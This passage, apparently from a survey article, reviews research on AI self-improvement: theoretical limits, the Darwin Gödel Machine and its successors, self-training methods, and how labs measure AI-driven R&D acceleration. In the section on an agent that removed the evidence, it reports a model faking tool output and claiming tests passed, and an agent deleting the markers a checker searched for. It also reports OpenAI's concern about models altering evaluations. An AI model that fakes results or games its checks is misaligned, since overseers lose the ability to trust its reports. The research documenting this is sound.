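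Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, stresses that the theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program has the property. He also doubts that the theorem applies to intelligence, because intelligence may depend on speed as well as on answers. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, people would probably have thought it less intelligent. A time limit breaks the argument about P. If P finishes only after a million years, the new program is too slow to count as intelligent, so the detector's output no longer shows whether P finishes. Fox offers the time limit as a conjecture. He concludes that whether a general method could recognise intelligence remains open until someone defines intelligence precisely.

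A self-improving system doesn't need a general method for assessing every possible rewrite. It can test whether a candidate solves at least 290 of 500 fixed problems, with an hour for each. The test takes at most 500 hours and always produces an answer. The system can also reject every program it cannot assess. This discards some good rewrites, but the system can still improve if it recognises enough of the others.

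### Kinds of self-improvement and what counts as a gain

Yampolskiy divides self-changing software into three levels by how much the changes achieve. Self-modification, as in the viruses, changes the code without improving it. Self-improvement, which he also calls weak self-improvement, tunes a system without replacing its basic method. His examples include genetic algorithms, which generate many variants of a solution, keep the ones that score best and vary those again. Recursive self-improvement, the strong form, can replace the basic method more than once.

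A program that makes other programs run faster shows why the last two levels differ. Yampolskiy imagines applying such a program to its own code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more passes there would be nothing left to gain. The program would have improved itself several times without finding a new way to improve.

In *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy also classifies recursive systems by how they find improvements. Some search possible programs for one that is provably better, as the Gödel machine does, while others use scientific skill to engineer and test a replacement. Self-improvement is direct if the system makes every change itself and indirect if it works with people or other systems. The 2015 paper describes recursive self-improvement as purely theoretical, with no working example, yet credits Schmidhuber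 with the first concrete algorithms for it, beginning with a 1987 thesis in which a genetic method was used to improve itself. The classification evidently leaves room for dispute about how much improvement a system needs to reach the highest level, recursive self-improvement.

For general-purpose software, the bigger difficulty is deciding whether a change is an improvement. Yampolskiy argues that no change strictly is, because a gain in one area always comes with a loss in another. Suppose a system scores 80 at chess and 60 at poker, and a rewrite would change the scores to 90 and 50. If both games count equally, both versions average 70. If chess counts for 60% of the total, the new version is ahead by 74 to 72, but if poker counts for 60%, the old version is ahead by 68 to 66. No proof or experiment can settle which version is better until someone chooses the weights, and a system free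 to choose its own could make almost any trade-off look like an improvement.

A rewrite that gives identical answers in half the time, using no more memory, involves no trade-off, so Yampolskiy overstates the point when he says that every change does. But such rewrites only make a system faster at what it already does. Adding new abilities will usually involve trade-offs, and the system may also need to test for a level of intelligence above its own, which Yampolskiy regards as an unsolved problem.

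### Whether there is a ceiling

Even a system that judges every rewrite correctly might run out of improvements to make. Yampolskiy outlines an argument that it could never start improving itself, because a system that can produce a more intelligent system must already be as intelligent as the one it produces. This argument treats everything a system could eventually achieve as something it can do now. A program that cannot solve a problem within an hour might spend a month writing another program that can, and calling the two equally intelligent would hide the important difference in what each can do in an hour.

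He also reports a result by the computer scientist Matt Mahoney. If each program in a sequence writes the next without any outside information, anyone can reconstruct the nth program from the first program and the number n. Describing the nth program therefore takes only about log₂ n more bits than describing the first, or about 20 more after a million rewrites. Yampolskiy infers that an isolated system could gain very little knowledge. But working out what existing information implies can be very valuable. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, yet nobody has worked out perfect play. The limit also doesn't apply to a system that learns from the outside world.

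Hall asks whether some level of ability lets a learner improve without limit. Many AI researchers called this idea the "bootstrap fallacy", because self-improving programs had always stalled. AM and Eurisko, programs Douglas Lenat developed to make discoveries, came closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted, but they too stalled. Animals also learn within fixed limits, and people do not show runaway improvement.

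A more theoretical argument concerns inductive bias, the assumptions a learner needs to generalise from examples. Stronger assumptions make learning faster but restrict what the system can learn. According to this argument, any practical learner must be limited in what it can learn, because one with assumptions weak enough to learn almost anything would be too slow to be useful.

Hall thinks the scientific community provides the best reply. An individual scientist can get stuck with the wrong assumptions, but members of a community hold different assumptions, some of which eventually turn out to fit the problem. He sees no upper limit on what science can learn, and argues that machines of human ability could form a similar community. He allows that a single system with human-level ability might not improve without limit, since it might be able to build a machine as capable as itself but not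 a better one. He concludes that unlimited feedback would require a community of AI systems at the level of research scientists, so any takeoff would be slower than some people imagine.

The comparison gives Hall's view some support, but not quite as much as he wants. Science has accumulated knowledge and instruments without redesigning scientists' brains, and a lack of visible limits so far is weak evidence that none exist. His practical forecasts have also been mixed. He expected early human-level AI systems to work as secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, but programming became one of the main strengths of language models.

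Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about a single designer. He measures intelligence with ordinals, which extend the sequence 0, 1, 2, 3, … past every finite number. The first infinite ordinal is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and, later, ω × 2 and ω². A program can represent an ordinal by printing programs that represent smaller ones. A program that prints nothing represents 0, one that prints that program represents 1, and one that prints programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on without end represents ω. A system can recognise some programs as representing ordinals, and its intelligence is the smallest ordinal greater than all the ordinals those programs represent.

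Suppose that system A designs system B, knows B's code and knows that everything B claims to know is true. A can write a program that runs B and prints every program B recognises as representing an ordinal. Because B's claims are true, all of these programs do represent ordinals. A therefore knows that its new program represents an ordinal larger than any that B recognises. By Alexander's measure, A must be more intelligent than B.

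The argument also rules out an endless chain of designers who each know the code and truthfulness of the next. Each step would lead to a smaller ordinal, and a decreasing sequence of ordinals must end after finitely many steps. A sequence that starts at ω, for example, must drop to some finite number n at its first step, and can then take at most n more. This part of the argument doesn't depend on accepting ordinals as a measure of intelligence.

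The assumptions are strong, however. Alexander's systems have unlimited time, draw every logical conclusion from what they know and receive nothing from their surroundings. He suggests that the argument still works for a successor that learns from the world, if someone tells its designer what it has observed. But the designer then gains knowledge too, so the comparison is no longer with the designer as it was when it built the successor.

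The measure also leaves out speed. A mathematician who knows a proof-finding program's code and knows that it makes no mistakes would count as more intelligent than the program, even if the program proved in an afternoon what the mathematician could not prove in a lifetime. An intelligence explosion could consist largely of such gains in speed. The requirement that the designer know its successor is truthful is just as restrictive, because Löb's theorem makes this hard to know about a successor with the same logic. The argument does not apply if the designer has only tested the successor.

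Alexander concludes that an intelligence explosion is not inevitable, but he describes a way around his argument. Two systems could each write half of a successor's code and keep it secret from the other. Neither would know the whole code, so the successor could be more intelligent than both. He compares this to a biological principle that no line of organisms can reproduce asexually forever. Secrecy probably isn't essential, because the argument would also fail to apply to two systems that shared their code but could not prove their successor truthful.

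### Experiment in place of proof

These results limit what a system can prove about a better successor, but the system can still build one and test it. According to Yampolskiy, the AI researchers Nivel and Thórisson regard experiment as the only workable approach to programs that write their own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 takes this approach, replacing the proofs in Schmidhuber's design with tests on programming tasks.

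A system that judges its rewrites by experiment has no guarantee that each one it accepts is worthwhile. If it tries 1,000 worthless rewrites, and each has a 5% chance of beating the old score by the required margin through luck, it will accept about 50 of them. Retesting on new problems removes most of these but can miss faults that do not affect the score. Yampolskiy compares such faults to mutations, which can build up over generations until the system breaks down or misjudges its successors. If each accepted rewrite has an independent 1% chance of introducing a serious hidden fault, the chance of at least one such fault after 100 accepted rewrites is about 63%.

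A system that judges its rewrites by testing instead of proof also lacks the Gödel machine's protection against small gains that block larger ones. It usually compares a candidate's score with its current score, without working out what it might find by waiting. But the Gödel machine can still adopt a harmful rewrite if its axioms about the hardware or the environment are false.

Yampolskiy asks whether the parts of a program that contain its goals and test its work must stay the same from one generation to the next. If they do, every generation inherits any weakness in the tests. If the program can edit them, it can raise its score by making the tests easier.

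## Systems that rewrite their own code and training

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built the Darwin Gödel Machine around a coding agent, a language model in a scaffold that lets it read, write and run programs. The system rewrites the scaffold but not the model's weights. The tests are outside the code that the system is supposed to edit. Other researchers have let models produce their own training data or search for better ways to train.

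### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The first agent is deliberately simple. It has one tool that runs commands and another that views files and overwrites them whole. The system keeps an archive of working agents, which starts with only this one. It makes 80 new agents in a run, and each goes through five steps.

1. The system picks a parent from the archive at random, with odds that favour agents with high scores and few children. An agent's weight in the draw is w = s/(1 + n), where n is its number of working children. The term s = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) rises with a, the share of tasks the agent solves.
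2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a programmer.
3. The parent carries out the request on its own code. The result is a new agent, the child.
4. The child attempts 10 tasks from a coding benchmark. If it passes this first stage, it attempts 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the strongest agents go on to a further 140.
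5. A child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. The system discards the others.

With the formula in the first step, the system often picks an agent other than the best one. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and already has four children has a weight of 0.5/5 = 0.10. One that solves 40% and has no children has a weight of 0.27, so the system is 2.7 times as likely to pick it.

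The change that produced Agent 24 in one of the runs was typical. Its parent could edit a file only by rewriting the whole file. The parent gave Agent 24 a command that replaces one passage with another and stops with an error if the original passage is missing or occurs more than once. It also wrote tests for the command. Many later agents built on Agent 24.

The archive partly replaces the original Gödel machine's protection against small gains that block larger ones, because the system can always go back to an older agent. It also lets the system build on a bad change to reach a good one. Two agents in the line that led to the best agent scored below their parents.

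### Scores, controls and cost

Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot of programming exercises in several languages. They compared the full system with three reduced versions.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive, each agent builds on the latest one | 23.0% | 14.0% |
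| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The system made almost no progress without the archive. The version in which the starting agent makes every edit is a more direct test of self-improvement, because agents in it can't use their gains to make better edits. Its SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, and full self-modification added another 11. So most of the improvement came from searching with a fixed editor, and self-modification contributed a little over a third. That share is uncertain because the budgets were unequal. A two-week run of the full system on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while a run without the archive or without self-modification cost about $10,000.

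The Polyglot scores in the table come from the tasks that guided the search. On the full benchmark, most of which the search had not used, the starting agent scored 14.2% and the best agent 30.7%. The best agent's score was about 7 points lower on the full benchmark than on the search tasks, while the starting agent's did not drop, which suggests that some of the gain was specific to the search tasks. On SWE-bench, the best agent came close to the leading human-designed open-source agent, which scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks.

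The evidence is mixed on whether an evolved scaffold also helps other models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks with the original scaffold and 59.5% with the evolved one. But the scaffold that evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini barely helped the two Claude models, whose scores rose from 32.0% to 33.3% and from 35.6% to 36.8%. The better agents also tended to use more computation. One change makes an agent attempt a task several times and has a model choose the best attempt, so part of the gain may come from using more computation on each problem.

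### An agent that removed the evidence

Yampolskiy's worry about programs that weaken their own tests came true in a side experiment. After a long session, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes made up a command and its result instead of running anything. In one log it reported that six tests had passed when it had not run them. Zhang and colleagues gave the system the task of fixing this. The scaffold recorded special markers whenever the model actually used a tool. A checking program looked for those markers in the model's own text, where they would indicate faked tool use. The agents could not see the checking program while they edited themselves.

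In 150 iterations, one agent reached a score of 1.67 out of 2 by partly solving the problem. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two changes by removing the markers that the checker searched for, despite an instruction to leave them alone. Agents cheated in this way more often when they could see the checker, but hiding it did not eliminate the cheating.

The main experiments carried a similar risk, because o1 saw the benchmark's private tests when it wrote its proposals. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes for memorised answers and found none. The gains on other benchmarks support this finding, since stored answers to one set of tasks would not help an agent with another.

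### Successors in 2026

People created the archive, the benchmark, the rule for choosing parents and the instructions that o1 followed, and the agents were not meant to change any of them. Later systems improve some of these fixed parts or let the agents edit them.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents differently. It rates an agent by the performance of its family of descendants, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). The system draws a random number for each agent from a distribution centred near the family's success rate, then picks the agent with the highest number. A family with few results has a wide distribution, so its agent still has a chance of being picked. The survey also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which revises its tools while working on a problem instead of between rounds of testing.

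*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes how an agent chooses its edits. In the earlier systems, an agent revises its code after studying one failure, which may be a quirk of that task. In this system, an agent can also compare two of its own attempts at different tasks, or compare its attempt with one by an agent from another lineage. Suppose two failed tasks each depend on five parts of the scaffold and have two of those parts in common. If a single fault caused both failures, it lies in one of the two shared parts, so a random guess finds it half the time instead of a fifth of the time. Liu and colleagues prove that such comparisons help in a simplified model. The proof assumes that the comparison is sound, but in practice two failures can have different causes.

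Their system raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3% without changing the model's weights. The same scaffold reached 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Both scores are far above the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30.7%, but so was the starting score of 50.8%, and much of the difference probably comes from newer base models. Because 93% is close to the maximum, it is also hard to tell whether the gains would have continued.

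Agents can also learn from one another more directly. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), a group of agents evolves as a unit, and its members share what they have tried. The agents improved mainly through better workflows and tool use, and these improvements carried over between GPT and Claude models.

An experiment with tighter controls found smaller improvements. Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, gave every method the same number of test evaluations, ran each one twelve times, and scored the final agent on tasks that the search had never used. Their method predicts an edit's quality before running it, using the parent's score and eight numbers that summarise the edit's text. The score on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, rose from 81.2% to 87.0% with GPT-4o, and the Polyglot score rose from 57.4% to 65.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The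 Huxley-Gödel Machine's way of choosing parents came within 3 points of the new method in all four combinations of model and benchmark.

The same experiment roughly measures how much long chains of rewriting add. Before the main search, each run tried 96 edits at most two steps from the original scaffold. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HumanEval+, the best of these shallow edits scored 85.1% and the full search 86.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the other three combinations of model and benchmark, the full search scored more than 4 points higher. But Darzi and colleagues chose the best shallow edit using only 16 tasks, so part of that lead may come from more reliable selection rather than deeper rewriting.

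### Editing the editor

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the fact that editing an agent is a programming task, so an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at editing itself. Getting better at a task like judging research papers does not help an agent edit itself in this way. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes the procedure for proposing changes editable too. A hyperagent is a single program in which one part does the tasks and another part, the editor, rewrites the program, including its own code.

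In coding, the hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. The gap was much wider when the task was to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers. The hyperagents ended at a median of 71% over five runs, and the Darwin Gödel Machine at 0%. But the starting score was 0% only because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the hyperagents' gain came from learning the correct format. When the researchers rewrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's instructions by hand for the new task, it reached 59%, and five runs were too few to show that 71% was better.

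A transfer experiment gives the most direct evidence that a system became better at making improvements. The researchers took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics, froze their editors, and gave each editor 50 attempts to build a program that grades solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The median score of the best programs was 0% for the original editor and 63% for the evolved editors. An evolved editor that started from the original task program scored 62%, while the original editor reached only 10% when it started from the evolved task programs.

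The evolved editors had built themselves a record of past scores and a memory for notes. In one note, an editor recorded that an earlier correction had gone too far, with the agent now accepting 94% of the papers, and set a stricter rule for the next version. The evolved editors were really better at improving programs, though the zero again came from a formatting failure. Their advantage also faded in longer runs. Over 200 iterations, with editors free to change, the agents with evolved editors reached 64% and those that started from scratch reached 61%, a difference within the range of chance.

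### Changing the data and the weights

Two of the experiments in Yang's dissertation change the network itself, by changing what it trains on.

The first concerns small, specialised collections of text. A network usually learns a fact only after training on it in many forms, but a small collection may state each fact only once. Yang's method, EntiGraph, has a language model pick out the people, things and ideas in the collection and write new passages about how they are related. From a manual that mentions once that a valve protects a pump, it might write passages explaining what the valve is for and what would happen to the pump without it. The network then trains on all these passages, which puts some of what the collection implies into its weights. The model that writes the passages can be different from the one that trains on them. If the writing model is stronger, it may add knowledge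 of its own, and the process looks more like teaching than self-improvement. Yang also tested a weaker writing model, which helps to distinguish self-improvement from teaching.

The second experiment fits the word "self" better. It concerns pretraining, the long first stage in which a network learns from general text. Yang fixed the amount of human writing available. Without a finished chatbot as a teacher, the model learned how documents in that collection relate to one another and used this to write new ones. It then trained on both the human and the generated text. Yang reports that the model's basic abilities improved in a comparison that held computation equal.

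In both experiments, people devised the method for making the data, but a model can also learn to devise its own. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 design by Zweiger and others as one that updates a model's weights with data the model generates. The design has two loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes study notes, and ordinary training code adjusts a copy of the weights to fit the notes. The adjusted copy then answers questions without seeing the passage. In the outer loop, further training rewards the model for writing the kind of notes that led to good answers. If three sets of notes led to scores of 40%, 45% and 60%, the model would become more likely to write notes like the third set.

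Here the model determines what goes into its own update, but people still choose the passages, the questions and the training code that turns notes into new weights. A long series of updates may also be harder than a single one, because training on new material tends to overwrite what a network learned before.

### Searching for better ways to train

In Yang's third experiment, a language model proposes ideas for improving the training method. An automatic system turns each idea into code and runs it in a test environment where people have fixed the task and the scoring method. The results guide the next proposals. Yang concludes that such a search can cover more configurations of learning algorithms than researchers could explore by hand. This is useful, but it doesn't show that the search would find a new principle of learning. The search also doesn't directly improve the model that proposes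 the ideas, whose weights stay the same throughout.

In the robotics part of the 2026 hyperagents experiment, agents wrote reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour as it learns by trial and error. The agents practised by writing reward functions that taught the robot to walk forward. In the final test, without further practice, they had to write one that made the robot raise its body as high as possible. The obvious formula, which rewards height, scored 0.348. The hyperagents' formulas scored 0.372, up from 0.060 for the starting agent. Their robots usually learned to jump, whereas robots trained with the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine's formulas often just stood tall. The agents had found a better way to train the network that controlled the robot, but that network had no part in writing the next formula.

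*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) applies evolution to optimisers, procedures that search for the best values of a set of numbers. The goal is to start from nothing and evolve an optimiser that can learn. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, comes closer to improving itself, because it has improved algorithms used to train its own underlying model.

### How the systems fare on the five conditions

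Each entry in the table gives the toughest setting of a condition that the system meets.

| System | Parts changed | Human help | More intelligent | Generality | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Loose | Strict | Loose | Loose | Strict |
| Hyperagents | Loose | Strict | Loose | Strict | Strict |
| New passages from a small collection | Strict | Loose | Strict | Loose | Loose |
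| Bootstrapped pretraining | Strict | Loose | Strict | Unclear | Loose |
| Self-written study notes | Strict | Loose | Strict | Loose | Loose |

Some of these judgements are debatable. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the hyperagents both did better on fresh problems, but neither experiment held computing time equal, so they get only the loose setting for intelligence. Although people designed the loop, nobody intervened once it was running, so both get the strict setting for human help. In the same run, the hyperagents improved at both reviewing papers and designing rewards, which are different enough to count as unrelated fields. The Huxley and Mendel machines and the search by Darzi and colleagues have much the same profile as the Darwin Gödel Machine.

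The table omits the search over training methods because whether it passes depends on what counts as "self". The search changes training code, as the strict setting requires, but the networks that benefit are test models. It would pass only if somebody used the new method to train a successor to the model that found it, and if that successor counted as the same system.

No system meets the strict setting of all five. The systems that run by themselves for many rounds change only their scaffolds. In the experiments that change weights, people run the stages, and most of the evidence covers a single round. Cost explains much of this. A scaffold search can try 80 candidates just by running them, but a similar search over weights would need a training run for each one. Zhang and colleagues suggested in 2025 that the Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite its own training scripts, but left that to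 future work because of the expense.

### Whether better parts add up to a self-improving whole

The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, accepts that the Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve improve parts of the machinery through which they learn and solve problems, but denies that they come close to a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. He compares them with attempts to make a living cell from simple chemicals. Chemists have made good progress with separate components but have not got them to sustain one another. Reactions that work alone can fail when combined, and in one experiment with lipids, adding another compound sharply reduced the yield. Similarly, a better scaffold, better data and a better training method might each work separately without forming a self-sustaining process.

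He also argues that present systems improve only towards objectives that people supply, whereas the great advances in science changed the framework in which people worked. "What is the gradient from Newtonian mechanics to general relativity?" he asks. He thinks anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion has to explain how optimisation could produce new frameworks ever faster. He expects people to make the major improvements in AI that need new ideas for the foreseeable future.

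Klainerman is right about what the experiments have shown so far, and the researchers who built the hyperagents agree with him. They write that their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement, because the tasks, base model and evaluation method stayed fixed. His analogy is less convincing. A cell can't reproduce until all its essential parts work together, but AI research already works, with people doing whatever machines can't, so machines can take over one job at a time without stopping it.

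Another problem with the argument about new frameworks is that self-improvement doesn't require them. None of the changes that took the Darwin Gödel Machine from 20% to 50% was a conceptual breakthrough, and a system could become much more capable through thousands of changes as ordinary as a better editing tool. Such a system could, however, run out of useful ordinary changes. The version with a fixed editor improved quickly at first and then slowed, and nobody knows how much longer the full system would have kept improving after its 80 iterations. An experiment that let one system change its scaffold, data and training method together over many rounds could test whether each further point of improvement requires more resources than the last.

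## How much AI speeds up its own developers

The self-editing agents mostly worked alone, on small budgets. At the companies that build the leading models, staff work with the newest model to produce the next one, using it to write training code, run experiments and interpret the results. A yes-or-no software test is of little use to these companies because they need to know how much faster AI makes their research, and how large a speedup calls for extra precautions.

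Three of these companies give an answer in their safety policies, which set thresholds for AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. A threshold is a level of ability or speed that a company agrees in advance to treat as a reason for stronger safeguards.

### Three companies' thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which rates dangerous capabilities, has a category called AI Self-Improvement. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the High level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it can fully automate AI R&D. As evidence of this, OpenAI would accept either an agent that outperforms human research scientists or a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.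 OpenAI may have changed the wording since then.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has separate levels for acceleration and automation. The acceleration level applies when the use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster, for example twice as fast as in 2020–2024. A model reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost.

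Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its Responsible Scaling Policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) paraphrases the version in force since July 2026. To meet the threshold, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The doubling must also plausibly come from AI automating the research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

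A company can check OpenAI's High level before it releases a model, by giving the model research tasks. Checking a speed threshold takes months of results, and by then the company's staff may have been using the model for months. A speed threshold does cover the whole job, including the parts nobody thought to test, but it needs something like Anthropic's condition about causes, since a company could double its pace through one good idea or a bigger budget.

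Of these thresholds, only the levels for full automation limit how much people may help. The system that improves is the whole company, with its staff, models and chips, so the question of whether a successor counts as "self" doesn't arise.

### OpenAI's rating of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released three GPT-5.6 models in July 2026. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the document covering the models' tests and risks, placed none of them at High for self-improvement. On 17 November, the company launched two more models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the efficient one for everyday work. OpenAI decided that only Astra meets High for self-improvement.

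The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, goes through the new system card and quotes its descriptions of five tests:

- In Internal Research Debugging, the model receives the code and logs of failed OpenAI experiments and has to find out what went wrong.
- In KernelGen 1P, it writes a small program for an OpenAI chip that must give the same output as an existing program but run faster.
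- In NanoGPT, it tries to shorten the time needed to train a small language model from scratch to a given accuracy.
- In PostTrainBench Lite, it gives an already trained model further training to improve it at one task, within a fixed budget of time and compute.
- In MLE-Bench Revised, it trains a model on data from a competition, and OpenAI compares the resulting predictions with reference solutions.

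OpenAI treats the debugging and chip tests as an initial stage and the other three as a secondary stage. All five cover real parts of a research engineer's job, which is what the High level is about. NanoGPT and PostTrainBench Lite also involve training code and weights, which the strict software test concerns, but these belong to another network, usually a much smaller one. None of the tests requires Astra to improve itself or to decide which experiments are worth running.

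Mowshowitz called the gain on NanoGPT a huge jump, and thought it was typical of how quickly a model can go from being little help with a task to being a lot. He thought the five tests didn't give a good enough picture by themselves, but did when combined with the company's experience of using the model. He also said that Astra and Sol scored almost the same on OpenAI's index of general capability. If so, the difference in rating probably reflects particular research skills more than overall ability.

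OpenAI described Astra as the first model at the High level that it was deploying externally, so an internal model may have reached that level earlier. One danger OpenAI lists is that such a model could alter evaluation code or results, or mislead researchers about experiments, in ways that look like ordinary work. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments did something similar when it removed the markers that a checker was searching for.

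### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best outside evidence on this speed-up comes from METR, a non-profit that tests leading AI models. Anthropic invited METR to examine internal data and interview staff, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to the news site Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use models for free, mostly to analyse data. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

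The access was unusually good. According to extracts that Mowshowitz published, it included scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, lines of code, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive in a few cases. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

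METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was highly uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that is easy to check, such as making a program pass its tests. METR was unsure how far the speedup carried over to wider, messier abilities. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the team also had some internal disagreements.

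The public can check only part of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything non-public, removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could say that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, but it could not publish the evidence. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement for most of the case. The main evidence they can still examine is an index of benchmark scores.

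### What "twice as fast" means on the index

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. Anthropic has its own version, AECI. According to the page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. It gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and looks for the values that best explain all the results together. In its simplest form, the share of a benchmark's tasks that a model solves is:

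share solved = 1/(1 + e^(−(C − D)))

For example, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 3, a model with an ability of 3 solves 50% of the questions, and a model with an ability of 4 solves 73%. Models with abilities of 6 and 7 solve 95% and 98%. The same step in ability adds 23 percentage points in the middle of the range but only 3 near the top, where a few faulty questions could hide the improvement. METR warned that scores on Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly close to the top.

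To look for acceleration, the analysts plot each model's score against its date and fit two straight lines that meet at a chosen point. They then divide the slope of the later line by the slope of the earlier one. Suppose the company's best model scored 100 in March 2024, 119 in October 2025 and 142 in October 2026. The score rose by 1 point a month over the first 19 months and by about 1.9 points a month over the next 12, so the ratio is about 1.9. At the old pace, the company would have reached only 131 by October 2026 and would have needed another 11 months to reach 142.

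METR's estimate from the real scores was also 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This is the basis for Anthropic's claim of two years of progress in one. The ratio doesn't mean that the models are twice as intelligent. The zero point of the index is arbitrary, so a model that scores 142 isn't meaningfully 1.42 times as good as one that scores 100. The ratio also doesn't show whether the pace is still rising, because the method fits one steady pace before October 2025 and another after it.

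The ratio is sensitive to the score where the lines meet. Suppose the benchmarks of the time understated the ability of the October 2025 model in the example, and its score should have been 122. The early pace would then be 22 points in 19 months and the later pace 20 points in 12 months, which gives a ratio of 1.4. Correcting a 3-point error in one score would remove more than half of the apparent acceleration.

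When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4 instead of 1.9. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might understate its models, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. After the GPT-6.2 launch, Mowshowitz suggested that part of Anthropic's steeper line could come from catching up and from a change of focus, since Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on Epoch's public index and has now drawn level. A company that closes a gap must improve faster than the leader for a time, even if the leader isn't accelerating.

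The estimate also depends on which models are included. An earlier Anthropic estimate, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR got a higher figure because it added newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. These include three that METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. With other reasonable methods, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Even the lowest is above 1, so some acceleration is fairly likely, but the index alone leaves a doubling much less certain.

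The mix of benchmarks in an index affects what the acceleration would mean. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd could not get a clear account of how Anthropic's index differs from Epoch's. His best guess was that Anthropic's has more coding and agentic tasks, where a model works through many steps by itself, while progress in mathematics drives the upper end of Epoch's. He would watch Anthropic's more closely, because coding skill is what would help a model build its successor.

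### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

AI capabilities can improve faster for reasons other than AI speeding up research. In an earlier study, Epoch AI found acceleration in three of four measures of capability and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Researchers could have developed this new method without any help from AI.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the pace first picked up. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, according to Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted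 version.

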